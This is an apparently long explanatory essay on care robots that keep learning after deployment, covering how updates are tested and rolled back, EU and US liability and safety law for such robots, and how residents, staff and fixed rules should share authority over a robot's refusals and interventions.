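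A digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular place or machine, would let a maker run thousands of simulated trials in a resident's flat overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. *Physical AI* cites RialTo, a system that rebuilds real surroundings in simulation to improve robots' policies, and SIMPLER, which measures how well simulated results agree with real ones in the manipulation settings tested. A twin can reproduce a flat's doorways fairly well, but the resident is much harder to simulate. For example, the resident's simulated refusals would include only the kinds the designers thought of.

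*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that testing an update before adopting it is worthwhile. The paper's robot gathers examples from its own work and retrains its policy when it keeps failing. It then tries the new policy on its next tasks, with the old one as a fallback. It adopts the new policy only if the targeted skills have improved and earlier skills have been preserved.

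In ten simulated tasks, this procedure rejected 5 of 12 updates. The robot ended with a success rate of 73.8%, compared with 65.8% for a robot that updated on a fixed schedule without checks and 64.8% for one that never updated its policy. Three physical tasks, each with 20 final tests, gave these results:

| Task | What happened to the update | Success without updates | Success with the procedure |
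| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup and tape | Rejected after trials | 40% | 40% |
| Pot with a lid | Adopted | 35% | 70% |
| Mustard and carrots | Never attempted | 40% | 40% |

When the researchers forced an untested update on the robot for the third task, it succeeded 4 times out of 20 instead of 8. That difference could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence for testing updates. The checks also did not fully protect the robot's existing abilities. On the three simulated tasks that the original policy could already do unaided, the robot with checked updates finished with a success rate of 80.0%, compared with 89.3% for the robot whose policy never changed.

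Qin and colleagues planted 12 faults in simulated updates to see whether a similar test would catch them. The test ran each new version and the current one 30 times, and rejected the new version if its score was more than 10% lower. It caught all 12 faults, as expected, since the researchers had made them large enough to exceed that limit. It also rejected 22.5% of the updates with no planted fault, so a maker using it might lose some real improvements.

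A test that compares each version only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. If ten updates in a row each lowered the score by 9%, every one could pass, and the robot would end with 39% of its original score. Makers can prevent this by also comparing each version with the one people originally approved. Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk by starting each retraining from the original policy instead of the latest one.

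### Releasing to a few robots and going back

A maker can send an update to a few homes before the rest. Suppose it has 10,000 robots with 50 encounters a day each, and an update makes them fail once in 1,000 encounters. If only 100 robots receive it first, there will be about five failures a day instead of 500. Those 100 robots would also have 5,000 encounters a day, so the maker would learn more in a day than it could from one test robot in most of a week.

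A small release reveals much less about rare events. If each resident falls twice a year, there will be about four falls a week in 100 homes, too few to show that the robot still responds properly. The maker would also have to stage falls. The people in the first 100 homes are in some sense test subjects, and they ought to know that.

If an update turns out badly, the maker can restore the earlier version, a step called rollback. Qin and colleagues also tested an automatic rollback, which restored the old version whenever performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught 9 of the 12 planted faults and was never triggered without cause. The three faults it missed were all in the same run, and each had lowered performance by slightly less than the limit. A rollback acts only after the robot has started doing worse, so it works better as a backup to testing than as a replacement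 for it.

Restoring a robot's earlier policy may not undo all the effects of a failed update. Zhang and colleagues' robot keeps written notes on what works, and after a failed trial of a new policy those notes may include advice to avoid a skill that the old policy performs well. The system therefore marks such advice as unverified once the old policy is restored. If a faulty update made a care robot keep startling a resident in the mornings, the robot might learn to leave her alone then, and that lesson might also need to be marked as unverified after the update is removed. The old version may also no longer suit her if her health has changed since it was last used.

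To go back to the right version, engineers need to know which one caused the trouble. Some of the 96 robots in the fleet could be running different versions of the shared policy at once. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a record system that links each version to its training data, its test results and the version it came from. Software then recommends whether to deploy the version, hold it, roll it back or collect more data, and a person confirms the decision. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a doctoral thesis, looks at how to trace a policy's behaviour back to the data that shaped it. If a robot misread a refusal, for example, engineers could look for the demonstrations that taught it to do so.

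### One robot or the whole fleet

These methods suit fleet updates much better than learning on site. A fleet update produces one new version, which the maker can test before anyone uses it. If a robot instead changes itself every night, each morning's version is new and exists only on that robot. With 50 encounters a day, a day without a failure would show only that the robot's failure rate was below about 6%, and that evidence would be out of date once the robot changed again that night.

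Central testing has a weakness too, because robots of the same model are not quite identical. Javed and colleagues moved policies from the robot that had learned them to a second robot of the same design, and the policies did worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. Performance improved in the two games where learning continued on the second robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports success rates of 93.3% to 99.2% on two robots that had supplied no training data, which is more encouraging for shared policies. Small physical differences probably matter most when timing has to be exact, as when someone is about to take a cup.

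A fleet update can spread a fault to every home at once, as Waymo's August software did to its cars. A mistake that a robot learns in one home stays there, but it may last a long time because the maker gets no reports of the same fault from other homes.

A maker could combine the two by training skills centrally and letting each robot adjust only a few settings on site, much as the feeding robot FEAST limits speed to low, medium or high. Three settings with three values each would give 27 possible versions. The maker could test every version to the one-in-1,000 standard with about 81,000 trials in total, and a robot could then switch among them for years without ever running an untested one. However, the maker would have to repeat those trials whenever it retrained the skills, and a robot limited to 27 versions can't learn much about the person it cares for.

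### Robots that stay the same

Keeping a robot fixed doesn't stop its surroundings from changing. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, describes how errors can build up in a mostly fixed model as its sensors, motors and surroundings drift away from the conditions it was trained on.

*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) suggests how fragile a fixed policy can be. Fourteen policies each attempted 8,000 simulated tasks twice, once normally and once with a sudden change to the scene partway through. Although the policies themselves stayed the same, the scene change made them fail between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks they had otherwise completed. A real home usually changes more slowly than these simulated scenes did.

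Residents can change even when a robot's software does not. A robot may have passed every test with a resident who said "no" clearly, but if a stroke slurs her speech, those tests are no longer evidence that it respects her refusals. Retesting only after software updates would miss this. A care home could repeat a short set of staged tests whenever a resident comes back from hospital or moves to a different room, whether or not the robot has changed.

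## Who answers for what nobody foresaw?

A robot in a care home helps a resident into her cardigan every morning. Over four months of learning on site, it has found that the sleeve goes on faster if it lifts her elbow and turns her wrist outwards. One morning it breaks her arm while making this movement, which no engineer programmed and no carer demonstrated.

Her lawyer can claim compensation in two main ways. In negligence, the lawyer has to show that a person or company was careless. In product liability, the lawyer has to show that the robot was defective, and the maker may then have to pay however careful it was. Foreseeability, meaning whether someone could have expected the harm, is central to negligence. It matters less in product liability, though it is still relevant to one of the maker's defences.

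### Negligence and the kind of harm

Reasonable people take precautions against risks they can foresee. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison of costs. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

```
cost of the precaution < chance of the harm × size of the loss
```

Suppose a device that limits how hard the robot can twist or pull a limb costs €200 per robot, and a broken arm costs €150,000. On Hand's test, the maker should have fitted the device if the chance of a broken arm over the robot's life was more than 1 in 750. The maker will reply that nobody could have thought this particular twist so likely, and perhaps its chance was only 1 in 500,000. But a robot that learns by trial and error could find many harmful movements. If there are a thousand, each with that same small chance, the chance that the robot finds one of them is about 1 in 500. The device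 would have prevented them all, so on Hand's test the maker should have fitted it.

The result therefore depends on whether the court asks if the twist was foreseeable or if a broken arm was. British courts usually ask about the kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while a boy was playing there and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have expected an explosion, but held that foreseeable burns from a paraffin lamp were enough for liability. A broken arm is likewise an obvious risk with a dressing robot, whichever movement causes it.

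German law offers an even more direct argument, because its Civil Code defines negligence as a failure to take the care that a situation requires and leaves the courts to decide what that means for a new machine. A court needs no new statute to find it negligent to let robots of unknown tactile ability care for people without extensive testing, or to leave out an emergency stop. On this argument, the careless act came before the accident, when someone put the robot to work without knowing how it would handle a frail person.

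The claim against the care home is weaker. The home probably took reasonable care if the maker supplied convincing test results and no similar accident had happened, but probably not if a carer had noticed bruises on the resident's wrist the week before and done nothing. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that some operators of risky digital technology should be liable even when they were not at fault, but the EU has not adopted this. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025, so negligence is still mostly governed by national law.

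### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition because it can predict what the machine will do. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it encounters after sale, so its maker cannot predict it, even in principle, and neither can its operator. Society would then have to give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

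The German argument about testing answers part of this question. People who release a machine they can't predict usually know they can't, and they still control how long they test it, how much force it can use and whether it works with frail people.

The law can also make someone pay without blaming anyone. Prussia made railway companies liable for accidents in 1838, and German law now has similar rules for cars, aircraft and medicines. One justification is that whoever profits from a risky technology should bear its costs. When several parties are liable for the same injury, the resident can claim the full amount from whichever is easiest to sue, and the parties can divide the cost among themselves later.

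These replies largely close the gap for compensation. They do less for a daughter who wants somebody to admit wrongdoing, because strict liability can require payment even when nobody did anything wrong. Making the robot itself liable, an idea the European Parliament raised in 2017, would not help her either, and the robot would have no money to pay compensation.

### When a robot that learns is defective

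Bertolini's view that a learning robot is still a product has largely prevailed in EU law. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than first set, following the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Robots sold earlier generally stay under the old rules.

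The resident has to prove that she was injured, that the robot was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the needs of the people the product is meant for, so the maker of a care robot can't defend itself by arguing that her bones were unusually brittle. It also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in the manual.

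Courts also have to consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after sale. According to the recitals of the Product Liability Directive, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should stay liable when that behaviour causes harm. This comes close to answering Matthias directly. However, not every surprising movement is a defect. If the robot had learned to hum while dressing her and the humming had led to a fall, she would struggle to show that the robot was unsafe.

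The date of the defect used to matter a great deal. Under the 1985 directive, a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. The robot left the factory without the wrist movement, so its maker could try this defence. Her lawyer would reply that the real defect was that the robot had never had a limit on its force.

The new Directive makes that dispute less important. A product stays within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. The manufacturer can't use the late-defect defence for software within its control, for a failure to supply updates needed for safety, or for a substantial modification (a change large enough for the law to treat the result as a new product). An AI system's continuous learning can cause such a modification. The law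 then treats the robot as re-entering the market when the change happens, which restarts the ten-year period after which most claims expire.

A robot sold in 2025 might come under the new rules if it learned enough in 2027. No court has decided how much learning would be enough.

Foresight matters again under the development-risk defence, which lets a maker escape liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the particular maker knew. The new Directive applies this test to the whole period in which the maker controls the product. The robot's maker would therefore have to show that nobody could have discovered the danger on the day of sale or at any time during the four months of learning.

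A manufacturer would find it difficult to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Nobody may have been able to predict exactly how the robot would twist a person's arm, but engineers have long known that trial and error can produce harmful shortcuts, and doctors know how much force breaks an old person's arm. Judges also assess the robot after the accident, when a different design seems obvious. Countries may restrict this defence further for particular products if the public interest justifies it.

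Foresight matters more in American law. Many state courts treat a design as defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. A lawyer in those courts would have to argue, as in *Hughes*, that the relevant risk was a broken arm.

The resident can hardly explain how a neural network made the robot twist her wrist. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence in a form people can understand. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, or was a likely cause of her injury. The maker can dispute this. The court also presumes a defect if the robot cannot keep the logs that the law requires.

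Suppose instead that she had taught the robot to pull harder by repeatedly telling it to hurry up. Under German law, her carelessness could reduce her compensation. But makers have to expect users to ask for things that may hurt them, and a maximum force that no user can change is an obvious precaution. In this case, liability law gives makers a reason to build the same kind of shield that Mulkana and colleagues built for their robot arm.

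The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover invasions of privacy or discrimination on their own. If a care robot learned to tell a woman's daughter about a fall the woman wanted kept secret, the woman would have to rely on other law, such as data protection. If it learned to rush her every morning without hurting her, she might have no claim against anyone. Liability therefore gives makers a much stronger reason to prevent physical injury than to prevent disrespectful treatment.

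### The Machinery Regulation

Safety law sets out what the maker must do before any accident that might lead to compensation. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the term "robot" never appears in the regulation but that most robots count as machinery.

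Before selling a robot, its maker has to assess the risks across the product's life, including hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale from intended changes in the robot's behaviour. The maker in our example never intended the wrist movement, but it did intend the robot to find quicker ways to dress people. A regulator could reasonably expect the maker to check whether those quicker ways could injure a shoulder or a wrist.

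The Machinery Regulation then restricts what the robot may learn:

- A self-evolving machine may not act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

The restriction on task and movement space would stop a dressing robot from lifting its resident out of bed. It probably wouldn't have prevented her injury, because turning her wrist was part of dressing her and happened where the robot normally works. The ban on hazardous changes looks more useful. Read strictly, though, it would prevent almost any learning that involves touch, because almost any new way of pulling a sleeve could hurt somebody. A maker could comply more sensibly by fixing limits on the robot's force and twisting,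 and letting it learn only within them.

The rules on outside assessment also give makers a reason to keep learning out of the parts that protect people. If machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, the maker has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. A learned detector that stops the arm when someone's hand is in the way could need this assessment. A learned dressing technique behind a fixed force limit might not, because the limit performs the safety function.

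The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers a detector that its maker trained by machine learning and then froze.

A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if it happens after sale, by physical or digital means, and the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, and make new protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. The wrist movement increased a risk, but if the maker could remove it by changing one software setting, it might not meet the last condition. A robot can therefore learn behaviour dangerous enough to break a person's arm and still not need a new assessment.

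The Machinery Regulation places the duty to reassess on "the person that carries out the substantial modification". That person is easy to identify when a technician fits a stronger motor, but much harder to identify when a robot modifies itself. The obvious candidate is the maker that designed it to do so.

Some home robots may fall outside these rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if certain electrical or radio equipment laws cover them. The maker of a general household robot such as NEO might argue that this exclusion applies to its product. That would be harder to argue for a robot sold to dress people in care homes.

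### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, deals with learning more explicitly. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in some products that need an outside assessment. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system keeps learning after sale, changes that its provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

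For example, the maker might document that its robot will learn to pull a sleeve with 5 to 15 newtons of force, and test it across that range. The robot could then settle on 8 newtons for one resident and 12 for another without a new assessment. The exemption would not cover turning a resident's wrist, because the documents don't include that movement.

In July 2026 the EU changed which robots this covers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed high-risk AI in machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add similar requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, this amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

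The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's requirements, including those on risk management, logs, human oversight and accuracy. One of them is a duty to control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it learns next. The Commission must also reflect the articles on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. But the exemption for changes determined in advance is in a different part of the Act and is not among the provisions the Commission has to include.

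The Machinery Regulation's definition may fill that gap, because a change "foreseen or planned" by the manufacturer is not substantial there either. But after an accident, a manufacturer could claim to have foreseen almost anything. The AI Act's version is harder to abuse because the manufacturer must have written the change down beforehand. The Commission should include that condition in the new machinery requirements.

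Technical standards are also late. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that no harmonised machinery standards on AI are available yet, although the essential safety requirements apply in full. Until machinery standards are available, makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

Some care robots may still come under the full AI Act. The Digital Omnibus kept medical devices under it, and the duties for high-risk ones begin on 2 August 2028. A robot that infers emotions from someone's face or voice may also be high-risk as an emotion-recognition system, whatever kind of product it is, with duties from 2 December 2027. This could affect a robot following the curtains rule, which requires it to detect distress.

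### Medical devices and planned changes

Whether a care robot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. In EU law, medical purposes include treating or alleviating disease and compensating for an injury or disability. A feeding robot for people with paralysis could well qualify, but a robot that brings tea to anyone who asks would not. Mahler notes that a medical robot may have to comply with the machinery, AI and medical device rules together.

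In American law, too, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats eating aids, dressing aids and powered patient lifts as devices when they are for medical purposes. Paro, the robot seal from the Japanese care home, counts as a medical device in the United States, but a similar toy sold only for companionship might not.

Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve future changes together with the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which under FDA guidance from 2024 has three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the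 risks.

Suppose the dressing robot needed FDA review. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain the sleeve detector, provided the new version missed no more sleeves than the old one on a fixed set of tests and never exceeded the force limit. The maker could release an update without a new submission if it passed, and would keep the old version in use if it failed. A new way of moving someone's arm would fall outside the plan and might need another review.

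A plan can include automatic changes and changes that vary between devices, so in principle it could cover learning on site. But the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and "the robot will find better ways to dress people" would not be specific enough. The plans therefore suit central retraining better than learning on site, as do the tests described earlier.

Makers submit the plans as part of an application for FDA review, but the FDA exempts many simple aids from that review. The maker of a low-risk robotic eating aid might therefore have no application to attach a plan to, and would have to decide whether a change was big enough to end the exemption.

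### ISO 13482 and rules that learn

Laws leave much of the detail to technical standards. ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servants, physical assistants (such as devices that help someone walk) and robots that carry people, but not medical devices. A robot that fetches a cardigan and one that treats a stiff shoulder can therefore fall under different standards, even if their arms are identical.

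The standard requires makers to identify hazards, reduce them through design where possible, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about any remaining risks. It counts wrong autonomous decisions as hazards. If a robot might confuse a sleeve with a bandage, for example, the maker has to improve the robot's recognition and also make the consequences of a mistake acceptable. This favours fixed limits over trust in the robot's judgement.

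ISO 13482 is voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignores it would have trouble persuading a court that it took reasonable care. Following the standard doesn't guarantee safety, especially when a robot has learned a movement that the standard's drafters had no reason to consider. ISO's draft revision extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general. This should bring more machines under one set of requirements, but a standard that also covers robots in shops and airports may contain less guidance on how to hold a frail person's wrist.

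Some researchers think regulators should keep revising the rules as they learn from experience. *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* (Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) describes the LIAISON project ("Liaising robot development and policymaking"), which examined ISO 13482 among other standards. Developers already use online tools to find out which laws and standards apply to their robots. The project proposed that these tools could also generate data for policymakers. If many developers of dressing robots couldn't tell whether they were making medical devices, for example, regulators would know which definition to clarify.

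This would apply the idea of learning across a fleet to the law. Regulators would collect problems from many developers, revise the rule, and send the new version to everyone. It would share a weakness with the robots' methods, because the data would come from whoever uses the tool. Developers would report rules that are expensive or confusing to follow, but the data would not include a resident whose robot rushes her every morning unless somebody asked her.

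The Machinery Regulation already has a slow version of this process. Every five years, member states must send the Commission information on accidents, health damage and serious "close calls" involving certain categories of machine. The Commission can use this information to change which categories need stricter assessment. The robot in the example took four months to learn its harmful movement, so even a good five-year review would come too late for its resident. But if the requirements were revised faster, makers would find them harder to design for.

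### Freezing, updating and keeping records

The rules differ in how much learning they leave room for:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence law | In force, differs by country | Long testing, then learning within limits |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold after 8 December 2026 | Any approach, but the maker pays for dangerous surprises |
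| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Limits fixed before deployment |
| AI Act, for high-risk medical robots | Applies from 2 August 2028 | Learning that the maker planned and documented |
| FDA change control plans | In use | Specific, tested updates |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a broader revision drafted | Safety by design before deployment |

Learning within limits fits most of these rules best. Encoding and verifying the robot's conduct before deployment also fits well, because the maker then has evidence that it took care. None of the rules specifically favours a robot that interprets fixed norms on the spot, though such a robot may be better able to explain its actions. Open-ended learning on site fits worst, because nobody can document beforehand what the robot will learn.

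A maker might conclude that it should keep its robot unchanged, and the AI Act gives it some reason to. Under the Digital Omnibus, if one unit of a high-risk model lawfully reaches the market before the new duties begin, the maker can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A maker that launches a robot in July 2028 could therefore have a good reason to avoid significant improvements.

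Liability law, by contrast, gives the maker reason to update a frozen robot. If the maker learns that the robot twists people's wrists, it can be liable for not sending a safety update. Releasing an update also does not prove that the old version was defective, so the maker has less reason to fear that an improvement will count against it in court.

These duties depend on the maker's control, so a company that sold a robot with no means of updating it might try to avoid them by arguing that its control ended at the sale. It would still be liable for defects present at the time of sale, and a court could count the inability to receive safety updates as one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers of most connected products to provide security updates.

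Good records help a maker under almost every liability rule, because they show what it tested, which changes it planned and which version was running. Without them, a court may presume that the robot was defective. Robots that log the explicit rules they apply, as Waldner and colleagues' arm did, therefore have some advantage. A robot running a learned policy might record only camera images and joint angles, leaving nobody able to explain why it moved as it did.

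But the law does not guarantee that the resident will get the record she needs. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to record how their software-based safety systems make decisions. If no safety system reacted when the robot turned her wrist, the log may not include the movement. The maker must keep these data for one year and the versions of safety software for five. Both requirements exist "exclusively" to show national authorities that the machine complies, so her lawyer may have to argue that a court can order the maker to hand over the records.

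She normally has three years to bring a product liability claim, from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. If her family takes eighteen months to find a lawyer, the maker may already have lawfully deleted the safety log from the morning her arm broke. A care home could prevent this with a contract that requires the maker to keep the records of any injury until the deadline for a claim has passed.

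## Who decides when the person in care and the rule disagree?

A care robot has to follow someone's instructions while it is dressing a resident, and she may disagree with whoever gave them. If her arm is broken, a court can decide who pays, but that decision may come months later.

If the robot follows rules written in advance, a resident who objects is disagreeing with designers, lawyers and managers she has never met. Other users may have helped write the rules, but they finished before she moved in. If the robot learns, its behaviour depends on who teaches it, which may be the resident, her son, a night nurse or an insurer. Leenes and colleagues point out that insurers may pay for care robots and even own them, and could program them to nudge people towards lifestyles the insurers approve of.

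*Robots in aged care* objects to letting other people's design choices shape older people's options, because this fails to respect them. The objection also applies to learning robots, since somebody designs what they can learn and from whom.

### Rules that work but lack authority

Rules built into a machine are hard to break, but Leenes and colleagues note that they may still lack legitimacy. The film industry, for example, divided the world into regions and built the division into DVD players without a decision by any public body. Traffic rules in a self-driving car may bind just as tightly, but a legislature passed them. Some of a care robot's rules will have similar legislative backing, but its maker will choose many others, such as how often it repeats a reminder.

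The legal scholar Roger Brownsword's objection to controlling behaviour through technology applies even to rules a parliament has passed. Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, compares a "West coast" community, where technology controls behaviour, with an "East coast" one, where citizens do the right thing for the right reason, and asks whether there is any reason to prefer one if both are equally safe. The article discusses the prison chaplain's fear in *A Clockwork Orange* that Alex, conditioned to feel sick at the thought of violence, no longer has a real choice. SCL's *Regulating Technologies*, a report of a Brownsword lecture, describes the danger as people acting out of prudence instead of morality. Leenes and colleagues give the example of a full-height metro turnstile, which forces passengers to have a valid ticket. Ződi and Bodig, in *Is Code Destined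 to Supersede Law?*, doubt that code will replace law in the way this debate suggests.

The objection is weaker for care robots than it first appears, because many of their rules restrict only the robot. A robot that always knocks before entering takes no moral choice away from anyone. The objection is stronger when the robot prevents a person from doing something, such as leaving a pan on the heat. It may also apply to staff. Leenes and colleagues warn that people forget a self-enforcing rule was ever a rule. If a robot won't lift a resident until she agrees, a nurse who has worked with it for years may not think to ask the resident when the robot breaks down.

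A robot can explain a refusal to show a resident which rule it is following. In an experiment, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) measured which replies people preferred when a command broke a norm, exceeded the robot's abilities, or both. The results suggest that a robot rejecting a command should always mention the norm. If the robot says "I've left the curtains shut because you aren't dressed", the resident knows the reason and can dispute it.

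The resident also needs a way to overrule the robot. Under the curtains rule described earlier, the robot refuses to open the curtains for an undressed resident who calmly says she doesn't care who sees her, but opens them for one who is highly distressed. A resident is the best judge of how much her privacy matters to her, so a better exception would apply when she repeats the request after the robot has warned her that people can see in.

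### Stopping people for their own good

Leenes and colleagues discuss an argument by Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who study the ethics of robots, that a robot interferes with someone's choices as soon as it turns off a cooker they have left on. The Sharkeys warned that this could start a slippery slope to "authoritarian robotics", which might include something like imprisoning older people to keep them away from dangers outdoors.

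A care robot can go from advising a resident to restraining her in steps that each look reasonable. It tells her not to climb on a chair, then holds her arm, then stands in the doorway when the path is icy. Each step depends on the robot recognising danger correctly. If it stops her ten times a week and is right nine times out of ten, it wrongly stops her about once a week.

*The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) notes that a straitjacket and a padded room would keep anybody physically safe. It also describes an older person opening a drawer full of sharp knives. A carer should not normally leap on the person, but might be right to if doctors had diagnosed severe suicidal tendencies. The right response depends on facts about the individual, which a robot has to get from a care plan or from experience.

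Prescott, in *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, questions how likely such slides are. Designers can let a robot intervene at the cooker and go no further. Leenes and colleagues add that monitoring by a robot may also give people more freedom, because someone who knows help will come can move about more and risk making mistakes.

### A cooker the resident could turn back on

The best-known attempt to strike this balance used an automated flat in a care home, not a robot. In *Evaluation of an assisted-living smart home for someone with dementia*, Orpwood, Adlam and colleagues (2008) tested the flat with one resident, who had quite severe dementia and scored 10 out of 30 on a standard test of memory and thinking. If he left the cooker or a tap on for some time, the flat turned it off, but he could override this.

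Orpwood, in *The design and evaluation of new technologies to support people with dementia*, describes the method as imitating a carer. The flat detects a problem, prompts the resident, intervenes only if he doesn't respond, and then reassures him. At night it worked like this:

| What he did | What the flat did |
| --- | --- |
| Got out of bed | Faded a light on, and a recorded voice told him the toilet light was on |
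| Wandered for a while | Nothing |
| Wandered for more than 10 minutes | The voice told him he should go back to bed |
| Was still wandering after 15 minutes | Alerted care staff |
| Got back into bed | Faded the light off after three minutes |

The second row matters as much as the others. He could walk about his own flat at night for ten minutes without anyone commenting.

After the researchers switched the support on, his sleep rose from about 3.5 to 5.5 hours a night, he wandered half as often, and he regained urinary continence. These are large improvements, but the researchers compared only one man before and after, so something else may have contributed.

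The override is useful because nobody has to judge the man's state of mind. He won't turn the cooker back on if he has forgotten it, but if he is making a stew, he will probably notice that it has gone off and restart it. In the SLEEC rule "turn the cooker off unless he turns it back on", his action would be the defeater. If he restarted it and then wandered away, the timer would turn it off again. His override shouldn't extend to a smoke or gas alarm, though, because the upstairs neighbours haven't agreed to share his risks.

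A small design change can give someone else the authority to decide. DLF's *Living with dementia* describes a cooker isolator with a PIN pad on the wall. If only his daughter knows the PIN, a man with dementia can't use the cooker until she visits.

Housing LIN's *Piloting Smart Home Technology in ECH for People with Dementia* describes what seems to be the same flat, in Lewisham. The user was meant to stay in control, with outside support only for agreed risks such as cooker safety and walking at night. It is hard to know how much a man with such severe dementia could have agreed to. The designers consulted his daughter and care workers at length, so the system's legitimacy depended mostly on people who knew him and on his being able to override it.

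It also used a recording of his daughter's voice, which he may have mistaken for her. Chan (2020), in *Trust in and Ethical Design of Carebots*, would allow a care robot to deceive a vulnerable person only if the developer means well, the person benefits, no workable alternative exists, and no other method would infringe the person's autonomy less. The recording probably meets the first two conditions. It would fail the third if an obviously artificial voice would have worked just as well.

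### What people in one nursing home wanted

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* describes a study in a Swiss nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. The 23 participants were eight caregivers, five therapists, five residents, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's six tasks. The researchers also held two focus groups and ended up with 22 values. Participants mentioned competence most often. Autonomy ranked much lower, perhaps because it came up mainly when residents refused something.

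Everyone agreed that a resident could refuse therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. They agreed less about the walk back. Some residents wanted to return alone, and one didn't want to "burden" the robot. A caregiver replied that some residents can't assess the danger and that "safety comes first". The study recommends that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then tell staff, who can step in. A nurse might still overrule the resident a minute later, but the nurse can see how steady the resident is and can answer for the decision.

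Five residents in one home can't represent residents elsewhere, and a staff member sat in on their focus group, which may have discouraged criticism. Even these few disagreed about something as simple as how the robot should enter a bedroom. One was content for it to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, describe tensions between older people, relatives and professional carers when a robot monitors someone at home.

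Engineers can sometimes reduce a conflict instead of deciding whose view prevails. The Swiss study describes earlier research on a camera that watches for falls in the bathroom. Medical staff were inclined to respect a person's request to stop filming, but caregivers thought watching was part of their duty. The researchers then designed software that analyses the movements of a person's joints and doesn't store the camera's images.

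### When someone refuses medicine

In a 2025 paper, Townsend and colleagues worked through a harder conflict, in which a care robot offers medicine and the user refuses it. Stakeholders decide beforehand which principle takes priority, and the robot carries out their choice without negotiating with the user. Townsend and colleagues suggest that the stakeholders imagine not knowing which role they will have, a device from the philosopher John Rawls, so that each has to consider being the patient. The case is hypothetical, and no stakeholders took part.

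The researchers map the choice on a decision ladder. One side goes up from the first alert to the facts of the situation, the top compares options with goals, and the other side goes down to the robot's actions. It produces these rules:

| Medicine | Example | What the robot does after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical and urgent | Asthma inhaler | Gives it and calls support within one minute |
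| Critical, less urgent | Antibiotic | Gives it and calls support within two hours |
| Not critical | Vitamin | Accepts the refusal and counts it |
| Not critical, refused ten times | Vitamin | Calls support and restarts the count |

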